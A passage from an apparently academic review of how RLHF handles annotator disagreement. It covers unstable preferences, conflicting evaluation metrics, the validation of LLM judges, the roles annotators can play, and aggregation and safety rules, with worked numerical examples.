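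Gordon and colleagues cite evidence of disagreement both between and within groups. Feminist and antiracist activists labelled hate speech differently from each other and from amateur annotators. In a study of toxic comments, women agreed with one another less than men did, but Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.5 within both groups. Treating women or men as a single perspective would therefore hide much of the disagreement. This fits the NUTMEG results, where demographic groups helped predict judgements of politeness but not offensiveness.

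Groups of annotators sometimes disagree because they interpret the instructions differently, not because they hold different values. One group may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each group applies its reading consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the misunderstanding. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement, but training a separate reward model for each group would preserve it.

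### Preferences that may not exist

An annotator may also have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Later research found that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. They may choose A over B in a direct comparison but rate B higher, or respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

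If this is common among annotators, it causes problems for every method of handling disagreement. Suppose 40% of annotators have no preference between two responses and choose at random, while 90% of the rest prefer the short one. The vote will be 74 to 26, almost the same as the necklace vote. A soft label would show 26% support for the long response, although only 6% of annotators prefer it. The 40% have no preference, but a perspectivist model would try to estimate a stable taste for them, and a latent class model would treat their choices as errors in reporting a preference.

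Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking for this before deciding how to combine votes, and propose four tests.

| Test | What changes between the two questions | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time | No real preference |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | A preference constructed on the spot |
| Order | Which response comes first | Low effort, or undue influence from the first response |
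| Cross-item | The item, but not the value at stake | No coherent or settled position |

They would exclude or give less weight to answers that reflect no preference, and improve the questions when wording or confusion drives the answers. They would apply methods that represent several viewpoints only to the preferences that remain.

They looked in PRISM for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical content more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then classified the 44 cases with exactly the same prompt, response and model, judging that 25 reflected no preference, 14 a constructed preference, 4 confusion about the task, and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

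These cases give little support to the claim that the problem is worst for value-laden judgements. Only 4 of the 44 involved such content, and the researchers classified none of the four as lacking a preference. Of the 25 cases without a preference, 18 were greetings and similar exchanges, and the other 7 were factual. The researchers classified cases partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so this pattern was hard to avoid.

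The second dataset, PluriHarms, tests the effect of wording. People rated how harmful prompts were, and three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings for such a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The overall inconsistency rate for PluriHarms, 36%, is less informative because it includes four pairs in which one prompt was more harmful. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in roughly 100 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases the annotator rated the more harmful prompt clearly higher, as the researchers expected.

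Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, which the researchers take as a sign that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. A simpler possibility is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict annotators over permissive ones with equally settled views. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

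Defenders of existing methods can reply that an unstable preference is still informative. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, a model can learn that as a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable. But they object that the model would also learn from random answers and from irrelevant features such as wording. Defenders can also reply that ratings exaggerate the problem for reward learning. A person whose rating of a response moves from 87 to 54 might still prefer it to the alternative both times. People in the kidney study, who made direct choices, gave their usual answer at least 80% of the time on average. If the task allows it, annotators can say that they have no preference, and ties made up 26% of the annotations in MultiPref.

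Cost is a weaker objection, because a developer does not have to repeat every question. Repeating 500 comparisons would add little more than 1% to MultiPref's roughly 40,000 votes. If people contradicted themselves 20% of the time, those repeats would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Measuring each annotator's consistency takes more repeats. Collecting 20 from each of the 227 annotators would add about 11% to the votes and still leave a standard error of 9 points per person.

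## How the methods are scored

A developer who knows how much of the disagreement is error still has to find out which method produces the best model. Many papers report that a method outperforms majority voting, but they measure performance in at least four different ways. Let $y_{ij}$ be annotator $j$'s vote on comparison $i$, with 1 for response A and 0 for response B. Let $p_i$ be the share of votes for A, and $q_i$ the share the model predicts.

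1. Accuracy against majority labels is the share of comparisons on which $p_i$ and $q_i$ fall on the same side of one half.
2. Distance from the vote distribution measures how far the predicted shares are from the real ones. A common choice is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps for both answers:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(|q_i-p_i| + |(1-q_i)-(1-p_i)|\Big) = \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|q_i-p_i|$$

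3. Error in predicting each annotator compares a prediction $\hat y_{ij}$ for every person with that person's own vote, where $n_i$ is the number of votes on comparison $i$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j}|\hat y_{ij}-y_{ij}|$$

4. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained policy's response to a rival's, with ties counting as half a win.

Win rate evaluates the language model at the end of training, so it also depends on the training algorithm, the baseline the model is compared with, and the judge. The other metrics evaluate predictions about votes.

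### One set of predictions, three winners

Suppose five annotators judge four comparisons, and the shares of votes for A are 100%, 60%, 60% and 40%. The table scores three hypothetical models. The decisive model and the soft model predict that everyone will choose the more likely response. The per-annotator model predicts each person's vote, and we get its shares by counting those predictions. It is wrong about one person on each of the first three comparisons.

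| Model | Predicted shares for A | Accuracy against majority labels | Manhattan distance | Individual votes predicted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 95%, 95%, 95%, 5% | 100% | 0.55 | 30% |
| Soft | 90%, 55%, 45%, 45% | 75% | 0.18 | 35% |
| Per-annotator | 80%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 50% | 0.30 | 15% |

Each model comes first on one yardstick, second on another and last on the remaining one, so averaging the ranks gives a three-way tie.

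The ranking of real models can also depend on the metric. Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, trained five versions of an annotator model on each of the competition's four datasets. On the sarcasm dataset, a version given only annotators' ID numbers had the best AUROC, but a version given demographic information and labelling habits had the lowest error on the development data.

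Some of these changes may be noise or mistakes. On irony, the version with demographic facts and labelling habits had the lowest error rate on the development data (0.318) but the highest on the test data (0.353). On the inference dataset, the paper gives the same figures for error rate and F1 score (0.705 for four versions and 0.695 for the other). The ranking therefore reverses between the two measures, because lower is better for error rate but not for F1. This is probably a reporting error.

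### Distances that disagree

Researchers who score models against the distribution of annotators' votes can rank them differently depending on how they measure distance. Suppose annotators are unanimous on ten comparisons. One model assigns 99% probability to the annotators' choice on nine of them and 1% on the tenth, while another assigns it 80% on all ten. The first model has the better Manhattan distance, 0.22 compared with 0.40. The second has the better cross-entropy, 0.22 compared with 0.47, because cross-entropy rises steeply when a model is confidently wrong. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) reports both measures alongside the soft Brier score, which squares the gaps between predicted probabilities and vote shares. The second model also has the better soft Brier score.

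Cross-entropy includes the entropy of the votes, so a perfect prediction of an even split scores 0.69, which looks worse than the 0.51 scored by a prediction that gives a unanimous answer only 60%. Leonardelli and colleagues dropped cross-entropy from LeWiDi-2025 after earlier work found that it behaved counterintuitively. They used Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for rating scales instead.

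Wasserstein distance takes the order of the ratings into account by measuring how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. Suppose every annotator rates a response 4 out of 5. A model that predicts 5 for everyone has a Wasserstein distance of 1, and a model that splits its prediction evenly between 4 and 1 has a distance of 1.5. Manhattan distance favors the second model, with scores of 2 and 1, because it ignores how far apart the ratings are.

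When each comparison has few votes, Manhattan distance can also favour a prediction that differs from the population split, because the median of the observed shares minimises it, not their average. If the population splits 75 to 25 on many similar comparisons, the best-scoring prediction is 100% with one vote per comparison, 67% with three votes and 80% with five. Cross-entropy and the soft Brier score are lowest at 75% in all three cases.

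A model can also score well without learning anything about disagreement. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that a model that predicts about 50% for every item does well on contested items, where the real shares are also near 50%. In the example with five annotators, such a model would have a Manhattan distance of 0.40, better than the decisive model's 0.55. The paper therefore checks whether models rank contested items above unanimous ones and whether their probabilities match the votes, since a constant prediction fails both tests.

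### Circular tests

A method has an advantage when it is scored on what it was trained to do. Accuracy against majority labels therefore favors training on majority labels, and distance from the vote distribution favors training on soft labels, as in Kurniawan and colleagues' comparison.

The choice of distance can have the same effect. One LeWiDi-2025 team trained its irony model on the absolute gap between predicted and real shares because the competition would score it by Manhattan distance. The model tied for first place on that dataset, but this doesn't show that it would also have ranked first under cross-entropy.

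Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) found that soft labels beat majority labels on large datasets with many careful judgements per item, even when they scored models against a single correct answer. This result is more convincing because that test favours majority labels. On other datasets, combining soft labels with single correct labels usually gave the best results on the same test. They concluded that the form of evaluation critically affects how training methods compare.

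Win rates can be circular too, if the judge always sides with the majority. Suppose 60% of users prefer one kind of response and 40% prefer another. A decisive policy always writes the majority's favourite, and a proportional policy writes each kind as often as users prefer it. On 60% of prompts they write the same kind of response, which we can count as half a win for each. On the other 40%, the judge always chooses the decisive policy, giving it a win rate of 70%. Randomly chosen users would prefer it in only 60% of those cases, for a win rate of 54%.

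LLM judges tend to pick a winner on comparisons where annotators disagree, so the AlpacaEval 2 gains for RE-PO and RGPO don't show how users with minority tastes would rate the responses.

### Judges when several ratings are reasonable

Developers usually check an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with the majority label. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when a person finds more than one rating reasonable but has to choose one, a condition they call rating indeterminacy. Instead of a single rating, they ask for a response set, which contains every rating the person considers reasonable.

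For example, suppose that when asked whether a response is toxic, 30% of people would accept only "yes", 30% would accept only "no", and 40% would accept either. If everyone in that 40% answers "no" when forced to choose, the majority label is "no" by 70 to 30. An LLM judge with the same 30/30/40 split might instead answer "yes" whenever it would accept either, and so answer "yes" 70% of the time. Its majority answer would then be wrong by the usual test, which compares it with the majority label. A judge that never accepts "yes" would pass, although 70% of people would accept "yes".

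Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges with forced choices could lead to selecting one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge selected with response sets.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, shows how the choice of judge can depend on a value missing from the data. The researchers compared five language models as judges of toxic online comments. The human raters had given only one answer each, so the researchers had to assume a value for $\beta$, the chance that someone who did not choose "toxic" would still have accepted that label. They then measured how often each judge agreed with the human raters on whether to block a comment.

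| Assumed $\beta$ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 42% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on agreement with the majority label at every value of $\beta$. It also scored best on KL divergence measured in one direction, but Mistral Small scored best in the other. Mistral Small had the lowest squared error between response sets when $\beta$ was 0, although it almost never made the same decision as people at that value. A measure based on response sets is therefore not necessarily safer, especially when researchers have to guess what the response sets were.

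The same version proves that any two measures can rank some pair of judges differently unless one is an order-preserving rescaling of the other. In simulations, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the agreement measure did. The simulations tripled the total number of ratings rather than spreading a fixed number over fewer items, so this result doesn't contradict Dorner and Hardt's case for single labels.

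Guerdan and colleagues also recommend giving raters an option for every combination of answers they might find reasonable, such as "maybe" for those who would accept both "yes" and "no". When raters compare two responses, a tie option partly serves this purpose, but a tie can mean either that the responses are equally good or that the better one depends on how you read the prompt.

### Scoring against a probability

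Researchers can also keep the usual accuracy measures but replace the majority label with a probability. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They trained classifiers on labels from crowdworkers or from a language model (GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5). Three to six people labelled each comment in the evaluation set. An independent expert relabelled 120 of these comments and agreed with the majority on 96% of the unanimous ones but only 72% of the split ones.

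The researchers first scored the classifiers against the majority label, then against two posteriors, which are probabilities calculated from the votes. The vote-count posterior treats all annotators alike. If $k_i$ of $N_i$ annotators call comment $i$ hostile, the probability is

$$q_i = \frac{k_i+1}{N_i+2}$$

so three votes out of three give 80% and two out of three give 60%. The other posterior comes from the Dawid-Skene model. A classifier that flags a comment with a probability of 60% earns 0.6 of a correct detection and 0.4 of a false alarm.

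The table shows the macro-F1 scores for german-bert, one of the four pretrained networks they tested.

| Training labels | Majority label | Vote-count posterior | Dawid-Skene posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from people | 0.740 | 0.613 | 0.735 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.620 | 0.742 |
| About 25,000 from GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.601 | 0.720 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.616 | 0.724 |
| About 25,000 from Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.628 | 0.750 |

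The classifier trained on human labels falls from first place to fourth under the vote-count posterior and to third under Dawid-Skene. The gaps are small, and the top three classifiers were already within 0.004 of each other. Hakimi and colleagues stress that their main result holds under every scoring method. The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels still beats the human labels on three of the four networks and loses on german-bert. The result for Qwen3.5 is less stable. Its larger set beats the human labels on two networks under majority labels, but on all four under either posterior.

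The posteriors make different assumptions about the votes. The vote-count posterior assigns at most 80% probability to a label backed by three matching votes, which lowers every method's score and narrows the gaps between methods. The Dawid-Skene posterior assumes each item has a single true label, so it can assign a probability near 100% to one label even when the votes are split.

Under both posteriors, the researchers convert each classifier's prediction to "hostile" or "not hostile" before scoring it, so a classifier gets no credit for being unsure about a contested comment. This matters because classifiers trained on the larger sets of language model labels made 11% to 39% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Cross-entropy against the vote shares would penalize that overconfidence.

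### A fairer comparison

A fairer test of the four methods would start with one set of annotations that records who gave each vote. Researchers would train one reward model per method, then use each to train a language model from the same starting point. Every method would get the same comparisons and the same number of training steps. Otherwise, a method that lists four votes separately would get four times as many updates as one that uses a single label. Researchers would also tune each method separately, with an equal tuning budget, since majority labels may need a stronger penalty on the policy than soft labels do.

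The researchers would exclude some annotators from training. They could give a model of individuals a few of an excluded annotator's votes, and would test it on the rest. They would score every reward model on all three measures of predicted votes, so that no method was tested only on its own objective.

In the final test, researchers would ask users how satisfied they are with the language models' responses, and report the results for the majority and the minority separately. Suppose the majority makes up 80% of users. One model satisfies 75% of the majority and 25% of the minority, while another satisfies 70% and 45%. Both satisfy 65% of users overall, so the average would not show the difference. The researchers would need to define the minority beforehand, from users' answers to other comparisons. If they defined it as whoever disliked the winning response, the minority would be dissatisfied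 by definition.

Several 2026 studies use parts of this design. Hakimi and colleagues trained on equal numbers of human and language model labels and scored every classifier on the same comments, but they compared sources of labels rather than ways to combine votes. Muhumuza and colleagues compared three of the four treatments on the same posts, but trained only classifiers. Fang and colleagues used soft and majority labels through to the reinforcement learning stage, but a larger reward model scored the results. None of the three tested on held-out annotators or measured how satisfied majority and minority users were.

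Measuring satisfaction separately for a minority takes many judgements. When about half of users are satisfied, researchers need roughly 1,570 independent judgements per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two methods. If the minority is 20% of users and the researchers recruit at random, they need about 7,800 judgements per method to get that many from the minority. Four methods would need about 31,000 judgements, compared with roughly 40,000 votes in all of MultiPref.

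## Whether labels are evidence or votes

A developer who knew exactly how satisfied the majority and the minority were with each language model would still have to decide how much each group's satisfaction should count. That decision depends partly on why annotators' judgements matter. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play: extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every response. If a company wants its chatbot to sound neutral rather than excited, annotators should choose the response the company would choose, and the designers can freely overrule them.

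When designers treat labels as evidence, they use annotators' judgements as a reason to believe something. The belief may concern a fact, such as whether a recommended dose of a medicine is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people find a word in a song offensive.

If annotators have authority, their judgements give the designers a reason to act even when the designers disagree. For example, a representative group might decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a fact, but whether the chatbot should discuss it is a political decision. People don't gain this authority just by taking a job as an annotator. Coyne argues that the group must be a random or representative sample of the public, and that the developer must agree to follow its decisions.

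The necklace vote means something different in each role. Under extension, the designers can settle the question by saying which response they prefer. As evidence of public opinion, the vote suggests that roughly 75% of people prefer the short response. Under authority, the short response has won, at least if the group decides by majority.

### What each role requires

The table summarises Coyne's recommendations.

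| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to handle disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own labels | Treat it as error |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Measure agreement between annotators | Look for the right answer |
| Evidence of public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views | Don't expect agreement | Keep the shares of votes |
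| Authority | A random, representative sample | Don't expect agreement | Choose a fair voting rule |

Coyne thinks a single label per item is usually enough for factual questions, and cites Condorcet's theorem. But a single label discards the margin of the vote, which is useful even when there is a right answer.

Weighting labels by each annotator's estimated accuracy makes sense when the labels are evidence of a fact, because some annotators know more than others. But if labels are votes, the same weighting gives people less say because they dissent. In the example of two blocs with different standards, the Dawid-Skene model gave each member of the larger bloc a weight of 4.60 and each member of the smaller bloc 0.41. This is like an election office counting some citizens' votes at less than a tenth of their neighbours' because they had backed losing candidates before. Removing annotators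 who often disagree with their colleagues takes away their votes entirely. A developer can still remove people who click at random, but needs a test that doesn't penalize dissent, such as repeating a comparison to see whether an annotator gives the same answer.

Treating labels as votes does not always require counting them equally. Bachmann and colleagues point out that an AI system may affect some people more than others, and that the people it affects more may deserve more influence. That would justify weighting votes by how much each person has at stake, but not by how often they agree with the majority.

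It can be hard to tell whether the labels for a question should be treated as evidence or as votes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists could not reliably agree on whether chatbot responses were therapeutically appropriate, because they started from different clinical frameworks. A developer who recruits experts to settle a factual question may find that the question is partly about values.

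### What developers have done

Coyne classifies several well-known projects, mainly by how their developers explained their choices. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) is a clear case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff for choosing annotators. In Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, the researchers let crowdworkers interpret those two words for themselves and did not filter the workers for agreement. Coyne classifies this work under evidence, along with a DeepMind project that asked annotators whether responses broke specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice.

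Coyne's examples of authority are jury learning and a 2024 method that prioritizes the groups a model serves worst. Jury learning fits the definition only loosely, because the developer chooses who sits on the jury and a model predicts how the jurors would vote.

Some projects mix the roles in ways that undermine them. If a developer recruits annotators to represent the public and then removes those who disagree with the designers, the remaining annotators represent neither group well. Vague instructions can also leave annotators unsure which role they have. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but they could reasonably wonder whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. A developer may also claim that the public or independent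 experts made a decision that the developer controlled, which makes the developer look less responsible for any harm.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation in which the company openly kept control. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to sensitive prompts. A language model ranked the same responses by applying OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by the disagreements, postponed others and rejected the rest. The participants therefore supplied evidence of public opinion but had no authority over the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) comes closer to giving the public authority, because the researchers drew a model's principles from public input and trained the model to follow them.

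Coyne recommends collecting separate annotations for separate qualities and giving each set the role that suits it, such as evidence for factual accuracy or authority for political controversies. The developer must still decide how much each quality counts towards the final reward. Coyne acknowledges this and replies that the same three roles can also apply to that decision.

### One answer for three groups

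Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that keeping the full distribution of votes does not determine how a language model should use it. Suppose a user asks for a joke about religion, and the model can write a sharp joke, a gentle joke or a joke about something else. The table shows how much each of three groups would value each response on a common scale from 0 to 10.

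| Response | Group 1 (55%) | Group 2 (25%) | Group 3 (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp joke | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.95 |
| Gentle joke | 8 | 9 | 2 | 7.05 |
| Joke about something else | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

Each of four common rules leads to a different policy.

| Rule | What the model writes | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Sharp joke | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.95 |
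| Highest average reward | Gentle joke | 8 | 9 | 2 | 7.05 |
| Best for the worst-off group | Joke about something else | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Sampling in proportion | Each group's favourite, 55%, 25% and 20% of the time | 8.5 | 3.8 | 2.05 | 6.04 |

Majority rule doesn't account for how much the other 45% dislike the sharp joke. Maximising the average reward gives group 3 a response it dislikes, while the worst-off rule protects group 3 but considerably lowers everyone else's reward. Sampling gives each group its favourite in proportion to its size, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes as a formal requirement for a policy. But group 3 still gets the sharp joke more than half the time, so its average reward is 2.05, barely above the 2 it would get if the model always wrote the gentle joke.

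*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) develops several options, including a compromise that maximises average reward while limiting the harm to any group. If every group must get an average reward of at least 3, the best policy writes the gentle joke two-thirds of the time and the joke about something else one-third of the time. The groups then get 7, 7.7 and 3, for an overall average of 6.4.

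A developer can also divide influence among groups across many decisions instead of randomising each one. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) calls a ranking rule proportional if it agrees with each group on at least that group's share of pairs. Such a rule would agree with Group 3 on at least a fifth of pairs, but the definition doesn't ensure that these are the pairs the group cares about.

As in the Pell Grant example, votes do not measure how much each group cares, so they cannot determine which response has the highest average reward. They cannot identify the worst-off group either, because in the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted votes unchanged but can change which group appears worst off. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains on the lowest group's reward, therefore depends on the zero point the developer sets for each group's rewards.

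In the joke example, whoever chooses the aggregation rule effectively chooses the joke. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes applying a rule correctly from having the authority to choose it. A developer who gives annotators equal votes but chooses the rule alone keeps much of the power.

### The limits of a single reward

Sometimes no single reward can describe the votes. Suppose three equally large groups rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each group is consistent, but two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by $\log 2$ (about 0.69). This is impossible because the three differences must add up to zero. The model's best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50%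 for every pair.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this problem depends on the features that a reward model uses to represent responses. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of votes for one response over another, $\tilde p$ the average share among pairs that the features cannot tell apart, and $\Delta r$ the reward gap. The model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

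$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

The first term is the embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same. The second is the agreement cost, which comes from forcing the remaining preferences onto one scale. Richer features reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing cycles that coarser features hid. The researchers prove a similar result for DPO and show that training the features and the reward together does not guarantee a good balance. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot responses, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

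This does not mean that developers should prefer coarse features. In the cycle above, features that cannot distinguish A from C produce an embedding loss of 0.057 per comparison and no agreement cost. Features that distinguish all three produce no embedding loss and an agreement cost of 0.057, so the total is the same. More generally, a reward model can ignore new features that only add distinctions, so adding them cannot raise the lowest loss it can reach. The intermediate minimum in the experiments probably reflects how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards. It is more certain that better features cannot remove disagreement that no single scale can express.

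Halpern and colleagues describe other limits in their survey. A reward model that scores responses with one set of weights on fixed features can rank one response below another even if every annotator prefers the first, because the weights must also fit all the other comparisons. With only one comparison per annotator, a developer cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong, opposing preferences. In some simple models, two comparisons per annotator are enough to distinguish the two populations, which is another reason to record which annotator made each comparison.

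Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, even with only two annotators, pooled choices can fail to determine the average reward. If both annotators choose A over B 70% of the time, their average reward gap between A and B is 0.85. If one chooses A 99.99% of the time and the other 40.01%, the pooled share is still 70%, but the average gap is 4.4.

Nash learning from human feedback does not fit a single reward. It looks for a policy whose responses people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. In the cycle, that policy would write A, B and C equally often. Nash learning also limits how badly the policy can do on average reward. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average a method achieves. According to Halpern and colleagues, when annotators' choices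 closely follow their rewards, Bradley-Terry training without a KL penalty has at least about twice the distortion of Nash learning. No method given only one comparison per annotator can do much better than Nash learning in the worst case. But Nash learning does not protect minorities. In the joke example, the sharp joke beats each alternative by 55% to 45%, so the policy would write it every time.

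### One rule for safety

A single fixed rule is most justified when a response could seriously harm people outside the conversation. Anthropic, for instance, prohibits its Claude models from ever giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. The potential victims have not agreed to the risk, however many annotators approve of the response. Sampling responses in proportion to annotator approval would be especially dangerous here. If 5% of annotators approved of answering and the model answered 5% of the time, a user who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

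Anthropic argues that fixed rules also make a model's behaviour more predictable, more transparent and easier to test. Annotators who judge one response at a time may not see the wider risks. In its consultation, OpenAI considered whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, a risk that people's rankings of individual responses could not show. A rule set by the developer also makes it clear who is responsible if something goes wrong.

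However, Anthropic acknowledges that rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Because people differ about what is safe, a fixed rule can also impose one group's threshold on everyone. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found systematic differences between demographic groups' safety priorities in the DICES data, and warns that majority labels would obscure them. *PluriHarms* (2026) describes safety judgements as shaped by culture and notes that current systems do little to accommodate users' own standards. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers report what a safety limit blocks, who set it and whether it suppresses some populations' views more than others'.

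These objections are stronger for offensive jokes than for bioweapons, where the possible harm is far greater and falls on people who had no say. They are also as much about who sets the rule as about whether it is fixed. A representative group could choose a rule for the model to apply to everyone. Whether a response breaks that rule is then closer to a question of fact, so the developer has a better reason to give more weight to the annotators who apply it accurately.
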